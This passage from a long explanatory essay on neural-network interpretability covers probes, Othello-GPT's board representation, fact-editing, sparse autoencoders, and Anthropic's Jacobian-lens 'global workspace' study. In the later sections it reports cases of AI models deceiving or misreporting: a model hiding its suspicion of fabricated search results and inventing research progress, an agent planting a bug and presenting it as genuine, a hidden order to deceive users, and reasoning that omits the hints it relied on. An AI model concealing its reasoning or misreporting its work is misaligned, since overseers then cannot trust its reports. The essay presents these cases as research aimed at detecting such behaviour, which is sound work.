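| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe's 97.3% accuracy on real tags is the highest, but it is weak evidence about ELMo because the probe could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer scored slightly higher with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%). Even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

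Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

That explanation points to a weakness in the method, because accuracy on random tags should measure the probe alone but also depends on how easily each word's identity can be read from the activations. For example, a new kind of probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) got 74.5% of the random tags right, even though by other measures it had very little ability to learn a task by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb,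 but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible strategy is pure memorisation.

Researchers still use such controls, but now design them to rule out particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes internal states from a model's written reasoning and trains probes to predict which ones will help the model when copied into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, so they were detecting more than position.

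Even a selective probe can read information that the network does not use, such as the toy unit's third input, which has a weight of zero. Researchers therefore still need an intervention to show that the network uses what the probe reads.

### A board inside a network that saw only moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, took both steps using the game of Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times after it is placed, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

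The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in such lists. Each move was one word from a vocabulary of 60, such as "E3". Nothing in the training data mentioned rules, colours or a board, or indicated that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained on games with just three of the four possible opening moves still made illegal choices only 0.02% of the time.

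Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of tiles, while nonlinear probes were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer. When the nonlinear probes were trained on the activations of an untrained copy of the network, they were wrong on at least 25.4%. This comparison serves the same purpose as a control task, because a probe that could compute the board state by itself should have succeeded on the untrained copy too.

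To test whether the network uses the board, the researchers intervened:

1. They gave the network part of a game and used the probe to read the board.
2. They picked one tile and a new state for it, for example black in place of white.
3. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read the altered board. They repeated this at each later layer, since information about the old board was still arriving from earlier ones.
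4. They let the network finish its prediction. If the altered board allowed eight legal moves, they compared those with the network's top eight choices, and counted both the moves it missed and the ones it wrongly included.

Judged against the altered board, the network's choices averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The researchers repeated the test on boards that no legal game can reach, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because the training games can't have contained examples of what to play on such boards. The network must have been applying something like the rules to whatever its activations encoded.

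#### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations if tiles are labelled from the point of view of the player to move. The probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with at most 75% with "black", "white" and "empty". Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rules are the same for each when stated in terms of "my discs" and "your discs". Linear probes had failed with the colour labels, which had led Li and colleagues to think that the network's representation of the board was inherently nonlinear.

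The reason is that the points are arranged as they were when the linear probe failed on nouns and verbs. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and another is 1 when a certain tile belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. The second number alone is enough to tell "mine" from "yours". But the tile is black at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and white at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and no straight line separates the black points from the white ones.

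Once they had the right labels, Nanda and colleagues could intervene with a single addition at each layer:

new activation = old activation + α × direction,

where the direction stands for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one tile and α sets the size of the push. Changing the owner of a disc this way cut the average error from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the step-by-step method. Removing a disc from the board cut it from 2.73 to 0.02. Smolensky had guessed that patterns of activation might have parts regular enough to add and subtract, as in his example of a cup with and without coffee. In this small network, the parts are very regular indeed.

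Nanda and colleagues also traced how the network computes which tiles are empty. Once a tile has been played on, it never becomes empty again, so the network only has to collect the moves so far. Attention heads in the first layer do this by copying each move to later positions in the move sequence. A probe for empty tiles was 76.8% accurate before those heads acted and 98.9% accurate just after.

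The episode shows how a negative result can mislead. A competent team looked for a linear representation of the board, failed to find it and drew the wrong conclusion, because the network had formed different categories from the ones that seemed natural to people. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

### How unified is the board?

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. This doesn't fit the usual account, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), that the network first updates its internal board and then uses it to find legal moves. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough near the end, when few tiles are empty and most of those are legal moves. But changing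 the internal board still changed the moves in these late positions, and errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The network probably has more than one way of finding a move, and at least one of them uses the board.

Later attempts to reverse-engineer the network suggest that its representation of the board may also be less tidy than the probes make it look. The network seems to compute each tile with many separate rules of thumb, each good for a small part of the board, rather than with one general procedure for turning discs over. If so, "it keeps track of the board" is the kind of account Smolensky expected, accurate enough to predict the effects of an intervention but only approximately true of how the network computes the board.

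How accurately the network represents the board also depends on the training games. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 112,000 games from human championships. It chose an illegal move 5.17% of the time, and nonlinear probes misread at least 9.4% of its tiles. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on real games usually failed to treat two openings alike when they led to the same board. It also failed as soon as the researchers forced detours in its games, while a network trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly. Random games are much more varied than expert ones, which may have helped the network in the same way that shuffling helped with the biographies. But there were also nearly 180 times as many random games, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from the effect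 of number.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and found that they had learned very similar board features. Their method, which needs no labelled boards, reached up to 99% accuracy. The board representation therefore seems unlikely to be an accident of one network or a product of one kind of probe.

The inductive bias probe, in which an Othello transformer scored no better than an untrained network, need not contradict Li and Nanda's findings. They tested whether a network uses its representation of the board for the task it was trained on, while the probe tested whether fine-tuned copies rely on it for new tasks. Those copies may have relied on something else in the activations, such as which moves are legal next. A network can evidently use decodable knowledge for its original task without relying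 on it when fine-tuned for a new one.

### Where a fact is, and where to change it

Interventions seem to offer a way to find the place where a network keeps a fact. One popular method, causal tracing, works like this:

1. Give a language model the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
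3. Run the noisy prompt again, but at one word position, and in a few neighbouring layers, put back the activations from the clean run.
4. See how much of the lost probability returns. If it rises to 0.6, the tracing effect is (0.6 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.65. Those activations then carried much of the information about the city.

On average, the effects were largest in the early and middle layers, and the editing method ROME changes weights there. ROME worked well, and people took this as a sign that it was changing facts where the model stored them.

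Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, could complete correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at various layers, then used ROME to edit those layers to produce a false answer. If a fact's location matters for editing, edits should work best at the layers where the tracing effect is largest.

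ROME's edits did not work better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of that variation probably comes from the last layer. The result is still strange, because it means ROME could overwrite a fact at almost any layer tested.

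Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. It helped most when the edit had to make the model give the true answer to a noisy prompt. The researchers had designed this task to resemble tracing, and it has no practical use.

Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what several others have contributed. An edit can therefore succeed at a layer other than the ones where tracing finds the fact.

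This weakens the evidence from many studies that claimed to have found the part of a network responsible for some behaviour. They confirmed the claim by changing that part and watching the behaviour change, which is poor confirmation if changing a different part would have worked as well. The objection applies less to the Othello experiments, because they tested what a direction means, not where the network stores something. Their evidence is that a whole set of moves changed to the correct new set, whereas editing a single fact shows only whether "Seattle" is replaced by another city.

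The study used two older models and short English statements, and larger models may behave differently. Its scores also don't measure how an edit affects facts that depend on the edited one. An edit in the right place might update those facts better, even if it is no better at changing the answer itself.

### Looking for concepts without a list

A probe needs labelled examples of the concept it is meant to find. For Othello, a short program can produce the labels by working out the board from the moves, and Nanda and colleagues could draw on 3.5 million games. But it takes a person, or another model that people have reason to trust, to mark the conversations in which a model has treated the user as an expert. Self-supervised learning removed most of the need for labels in training networks, but people still need them to find out what a network has learned.

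A few hundred labels are often enough to train a probe for one concept, but a harder problem is that someone has to think of the concept first. A researcher who probed only for black and white would have missed "mine" and "yours". Verbalisers and sparse autoencoders are two attempts to get round this. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) points out that sparse autoencoders find concepts without any labels.

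The method starts from the observation that single units in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model encodes more concepts than it has units, by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. Directions for different concepts then overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

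activation ≈ strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + …

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the strengths.

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second makes every active entry cost something, and λ sets the price.

Suppose the activation is (3.1, 3.9) and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two, at strengths 3.1 and 3.9, rebuild the activation exactly. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 7.0 = 0.70. The third direction alone, at strength 5, gives (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and a loss of 0.02 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.52. Training therefore favours the single direction, which researchers hope stands for a single concept. The reconstruction omits the small difference between (3.1, 3.9) and (3, 4). Some newer designs drop the penalty on the strengths and instead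 keep a fixed number of the largest ones.

Real dictionaries are far bigger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 directions for a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide, with 80 to 320 active at a time.

Each entry in the dictionary is only a direction, and there are so many entries that researchers use a language model to interpret them. Korznikov and colleagues used a common procedure in which they collected up to 15 texts that activated an entry most strongly and asked a model for a short description, such as "math expressions". They then gave a second copy of the model the description and 100 texts, half of which activated the entry, and asked it to identify which ones did. The entry's interpretability score is the fraction of texts the model classified correctly, and guessing gives 0.5.

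The score measures how well the description predicts when the entry is active, not whether the entry affects what the model does. Testing that effect requires an intervention. For example, Anthropic found an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge and increased its activation, and the resulting chatbot brought up the bridge whatever the subject.

### Do the dictionaries find the model's own concepts?

If a dictionary lists the concepts a model uses, it should help with other tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by training probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they picked the dictionary entries whose strengths differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a probe on only those entries. They expected this to help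 most when labels were few, unbalanced or partly wrong, or when the test texts differed from the training texts.

Dictionary probes didn't help under any of these conditions. In a direct comparison, they beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of the tasks. Adding them to the ordinary methods and picking whichever did best on held-out data gave no gain on average.

An entry's description can be true of the texts it was based on but still too broad. An entry that a language model had described as "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, because the entry didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Other descriptions were wrong. An entry that picked out texts about Italy with an AUC of 0.989 had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors".

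The dictionaries had some successes. One entry responded to ungrammatical sentences and led the researchers to sentences in a standard test that human annotators had wrongly marked as grammatical. But an ordinary probe found the same mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues don't regard their study as a verdict on the whole method, and they acknowledge that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might give a probe only a slight advantage.

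After these and similar results, a team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that the critics had tested them on the wrong tasks. In the tests that sparse autoencoders failed, the researcher chooses a concept in advance and tries to detect it or make the model talk about it. An ordinary probe should be better at detecting the concept, because the autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. Prompting should be better at making the model talk about it, because developers train models to follow instructions. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. For example, someone studying which headlines attract clicks can check thousands of entries against the click counts, and may learn that surprise matters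 without having thought of it beforehand.

The reply is convincing about the dictionary's usefulness, but it gives less evidence about whether the dictionary describes the model. People can learn something about headlines from a list of concepts that predicts clicks, even if the model made no use of those concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues tested that question more directly by damaging the autoencoders and checking whether the standard scores got worse. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In a second, the directions could move during training but had to stay within about 37 degrees of their random starting points. In a third, they fixed the encoder at random values, so what each entry responded to was random.

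The second version came close to normal autoencoders on every measure. It scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90, and explained 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85%. It did equally well in a test of interventions, which tries to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own directions.

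Readable entries still depend partly on learning, although the usual scores measure its contribution poorly. A direction 37 degrees from its starting point could still reflect a good deal of learning, and the more severely damaged versions did clearly worse. With fully random directions, explained variation fell to 58% and the intervention score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.60. With a random encoder, only about 30% of entries got descriptions that scored above 0.7.

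Their other experiment used artificial activations, so that they knew the right answer. They built each activation from about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare, and gave the autoencoders the correct number of entries. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation, but the best recovered only 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. Directions may be easier to recover from real activations, since the artificial ones were random and independent of each other. But if the pattern holds, it is a problem for Peng's defence of the method, because the unknown concept an auditor most wants to find may well be rare.

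## A shared internal format that models can report and reuse

Even a perfect dictionary of directions would not show which concepts a model can put into words or apply to several tasks. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith expected these two abilities to go together. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) tested both abilities on the same representations in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

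The title refers to a neuroscientific theory of human consciousness. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately but share a few results through a common store, the global workspace. The experiments measure only what a model can report and reuse, and the paper takes no position on whether a model experiences anything.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) assess the findings, at Anthropic's invitation, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, had earlier found representations of "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT. He also repeated some of the experiments on another company's model.

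### The Jacobian lens

The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, takes an activation and ranks the words it makes the model more likely to output, either now or later in the text. They build it separately for each layer:

1. They take a prompt and one position in it. They calculate how a tiny change to each number in the residual stream at that layer would change each number in the final layer's stream, at the same position and at every later one. If raising one number by 0.01 raises another by 0.02, the rate is 2. Mathematicians call the full grid of such rates a Jacobian.
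2. They do this for many positions in 1,000 prompts, and average all the grids into a single grid, J.
3. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J. The result estimates the activation's average effect on the final vector.
4. They put this result through the model's own output step and sort the words in its vocabulary by score.

In symbols,

J = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(stream at position t), for t′ ≥ t,

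reading of h = softmax(W × norm(Jh)),

where W is the grid of weights that turns a final vector into word scores and norm is a rescaling step.

The averaging matters because a concept can have very different effects in different prompts. Suppose a researcher strengthens a direction that stands for France by the same amount in three prompts, and the scores of three words change as follows.

| Prompt | "France" | "Paris" | "euro" |
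|---|---|---|---|
| A question about a capital | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| A question about a currency | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| A travel story | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +1.33 | +0.67 | +0.67 |

Based on the first prompt alone, the direction seems to represent Paris. Averaging removes much of what the model does with the concept only in a particular context, and leaves the word the model tends to output for the concept itself.

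An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the output step directly to a middle layer. This works reasonably well near the end of the network but poorly in earlier layers, which use different coordinates. The tuned lens trains a map from each layer to the model's final output. On questions with several steps, it tends to show the answer but not the intermediate steps. Nanda explains that such training picks up whatever usually accompanies a concept, including things that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further computation, so it stays closer to what the activation contains now.

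### The J-space

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. The vocabulary has more words than the residual stream has numbers, so anyone allowed to add and subtract enough of these vectors could build almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly. It contains only the activations that someone could build by adding up a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, in amounts that are never negative:

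activation = 3 × "France" + 2 × "wine" + … + remainder.

The J-space part of the activation is the sum of this kind closest to the activation, and the remainder lies outside J-space. Unlike the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, J-lens vectors need no separate training and are already labeled with words.

The main intervention swaps the amounts of two concepts in an activation. Suppose the activation is (4, 1, 7), where the first number measures "spider" and the second measures "ant". The swap gives (1, 4, 7), and the rest of the activation stays the same. Real J-lens vectors overlap, so the researchers first have to solve for the amount of each.

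### Reporting what the lens finds

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" vector with the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

This is weak evidence on its own, because a J-lens vector is constructed to make the model output a particular word. So the researchers also represented each concept without the lens, by averaging activations, and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it worked in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder, scaled to the same strength, worked in 5%. Even that small effect disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering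 the J-space at later layers. Most of what the model encodes about soccer therefore seems to have little direct influence on whether it can name soccer.

In another test, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the vector for "lightning" while it processed the user's message. The model did not output "lightning" until its answer reached the point of identifying the thought, so the vector had made the word available to report without making the model output it immediately. The model named the added concept in most trials.

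A model may not report a concept even when it can. In a safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded one of its research teams. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", but the model didn't mention this suspicion in its answer. It ignored the results and described invented research progress.

### One concept, several answers

The evidence on reuse is stronger, because the model's answer changes to a word the researchers did not insert. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps like this produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku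 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had computed the number of legs. If the vector for "ant" had worked only because it contained a little of the vector for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The lens also showed the intermediate results of longer calculations. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

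To test whether a model uses one representation for several purposes, Gurnee and colleagues asked it different questions about France, each time replacing its representation of France with that of China. The model's answers changed from Paris to Beijing for the capital, from French to Chinese for the language, from Europe to Asia for the continent, and to the yuan for the currency. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the edit would have changed at most one answer if the model kept a separate representation of the country for each kind of question.

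France is one of the better cases. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each kind. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in directions that differ from the J-lens vectors.

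These swaps often change dependent answers together, which the leading methods for editing facts in the weights often fail to do. But a swap changes which country the model looks up, while an edit to the weights has to change the facts stored about that country. Beijing and the yuan may still be stored separately in the weights, as forward and reverse facts seemed to be in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments. A shared format in the activations helps a model combine facts it has already retrieved, but it wouldn't by itself fix the reversal curse, in which the model fails to retrieve the fact at all.

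### Processing that bypasses the J-space

The researchers next gave the model passages in Spanish, without stating the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it processed the question.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name an author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
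| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (a French sentence had been added) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the first four kinds of answer followed the swap almost every time, and the last two hardly changed. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so its presence there did not show whether the model was using it.

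Sometimes knowledge enters the J-space only when a question requires it. To continue a text with lines of even width, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers, and a swap that replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the model answered 46 without the swap and 65 with it. When they asked for the first letter of the count, it answered F without the swap and S with it.

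This is close to what Clark and Karmiloff-Smith meant by knowledge that is in a system but not yet available to the rest of it. In their theory, though, redescription is a lasting step in a child's development, whereas here it happens within a single prompt. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the mechanism that brings the count into the J-space.

#### Removing the J-space

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of middle layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was already likely to output next, to disrupt its reasoning and not just its choice of words. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Predictions of the next word in ordinary text changed much less.

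The model still did about as well as before at judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. It did much worse at translating, summarising, completing analogies and writing sonnets, where it fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems fell far less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered at once. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li's network could compare two people's subjects only after writing them down.

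Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive as automatic and those that suffer as flexible, but the boundary is unclear. Anthropic counts recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space, yet the model's score on TriviaQA, a test of trivia questions, also fell below Haiku's. The researchers say they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They also suggest that one could define automatic processing as whatever doesn't need it. Automatic tasks would then survive by definition, and the experiment would be a way of sorting tasks.

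### How much the J-space holds

To estimate capacity, the researchers added J-lens vectors to a reconstruction of an activation until the next vector improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25 vectors. Together, these vectors explained at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions explained.

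Twenty-five vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words it had read at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of 80 related words, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared in the lens within the first few items, including many it had not read yet. The lens was showing the category through its members. After a single colour word, colours replaced most of the animals.

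A model can report some of what it encodes and reuse it for many purposes, but most of its processing seems to be neither reportable nor reusable in this way. The exact proportion is uncertain because variance measures how much activations vary, not how much knowledge they carry, and the lens may miss concepts in the same shared store that have no word of their own.

The network's wiring helps explain why such a small part has such wide effects. In the middle layers, the components that transform the vector at each position amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. A few attention heads also specialise in copying J-space content from one position to another. Switching off the most specialised 1% of heads in those layers reduced the model's rate of reporting implanted concepts from 54% to 9%, but changed its most likely next word at only 5% of positions.

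### Training the report to change the behaviour

If a model reasons with the same representations it reports, training it to give different reports should change what it does, even when nobody asks for a report. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They stopped it partway through thousands of tasks, added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained it to answer with a reflection on ethical principles. They did not train it on how to carry out the tasks.

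The researchers then gave the model records of work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one instead. They asked for a progress report, without asking the model to reflect. On a scale where 1 means presenting the planted bug as real, its average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in the lens. Removing the vectors for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22, but the same removal made no difference to the model before training.

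The result was weaker in a second test, where the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. Training cut the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the vectors raised it only to 0.23. Nanda liked the technique but did not think it strongly supported the paper's theory, because several other ideas about how language models work could have suggested the same experiment.

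### A partial replication

Nanda and two junior colleagues built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They averaged over 25 short prompts, since Gurnee and colleagues had found that even ten worked almost as well as a thousand. He concludes that the core claims hold for Qwen too, but his results vary a good deal:

- Swapping concepts changed the model's reports in the expected direction, though only weakly.
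- Instructions to hold a concept in mind while writing something else had a moderate effect on the lens.
- Experiments on words in several languages, and on misspelt words, gave results like those on Claude.
- Experiments on planning rhymes and on arithmetic with several steps failed. Nanda thinks his team may have made a mistake, or that Qwen may be less capable.
- Swaps on two-step factual questions seemed to work, but swapping the final answers always worked better than swapping the intermediate steps.

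The last result may have a simpler explanation. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might never work out that the country is France. "Champagne" could activate a direction for French things in general, "capital" could activate another, and the two together could point to "Paris". Replacing France with China would still change the answer, even though the model had taken no intermediate step. Nanda thinks the timing of the swaps in Claude makes this explanation unlikely for that model, but he could not rule it out for Qwen.

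The replication is therefore weakest on multi-step reasoning, where the Claude results are most impressive. Nanda is still convinced that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory, and that the lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and give some false positives, so he would use it to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour and then use other methods to confirm them.

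### A set of concepts or a single system

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possible moral status of AI systems, accept that Claude has a set of representations that it can report and use flexibly. They are less sure that these representations form a single system. Concepts used in arithmetic and concepts used in fiction might each be easy to report and reuse through separate mechanisms, with little effect on each other. The J-lens would still list them together, because it picks out any direction that affects the model's words. This selection method also makes it less surprising that J-lens vectors have wide effects inside the network. The specialised attention heads are some evidence of a shared mechanism, but their scores are averages, and each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space.

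The lens can name only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", for example, shows up as two separate words that a reader has to put together. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases, and Nanda's team found that it reveals concepts the lens might miss with an English vocabulary. Entries meaning "what does this mean" appeared when Qwen read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Pushing the activations away from these entries made the model more likely to miss a pun, although Nanda calls the finding preliminary.

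The lens also lists words without the relations between them, so it might not show which of two shapes is red, much as in Minsky and Papert's example. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may well encode such relations in a form that the lens can't read. They also don't know whether the first third of the network has no reportable content or the lens fails there, and they can't make sense of some readings in later layers.

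The researchers were also studying their own company's models. They released their code, and outsiders can try the method on open models, but only people with access to Claude's weights can repeat the experiments on Claude.

People often invent explanations of their own mental processes. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, suspect that the J-space has a similar blind spot, because earlier work at Anthropic found that a model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. The lens can show the intermediate results 21 and 42 on the way to 49, but a model that can report these results may still be unable to report the steps that produced them.

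## Networks trained and tested to describe themselves

The obvious way to find out how a model did something is to ask it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got 95, it answered that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach.

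The researchers then traced the calculation through the model. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation built from features, and followed which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer. They found two pathways working side by side:

- One pathway handled rough sizes. It took a number near 36 and a number near 60 and produced a sum of about 92.
- The other handled only last digits. It had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

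The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two results together give the right answer. The researchers found no step that carried a 1.

They attribute the false account to how the model learned the two skills. Training on sums rewarded any method that gave the right answer, and training on people's explanations taught the model what an explanation of a sum looks like. Neither required the explanation to match the method. The model could still reuse arithmetic that it described wrongly. Features from the last-digit pathway were also active when it predicted the year a numbered journal volume appeared, which requires an addition that isn't written out.

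The trace is a recovered account, so it can be wrong too. The readable approximation misses some of what the network does, and the researchers wrote that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What written reasoning leaves out

A model that reasons in writing before it answers seems to explain itself without being asked. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours A, or an answer left visible in the formatting. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. They also corrected for answers that would have changed by chance.

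Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

The ground truth in this test is the difference between two answers, so it doesn't depend on any theory of how the model works. The difference shows that the hint mattered, but not whether the model could have reported it. A model may leave out a hint because it can't report it, or because it doesn't mention everything it could, as when Claude Opus 4.5 didn't mention its suspicion of the fabricated search results.

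### Noticing an implanted concept

To find out whether a self-report depends on the state it describes, a researcher needs to know the state in advance. Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this by creating the state himself:

1. He recorded a model's activations while it read a request to talk about a word such as "bread", and subtracted the average for many other words. This left a direction that stands for the word.
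2. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, and asked on each trial whether it noticed one and what it was about.
3. On some trials he added the direction to the activations at one layer. On others he changed nothing.
4. He counted a success if the model reported a thought and named the right concept.

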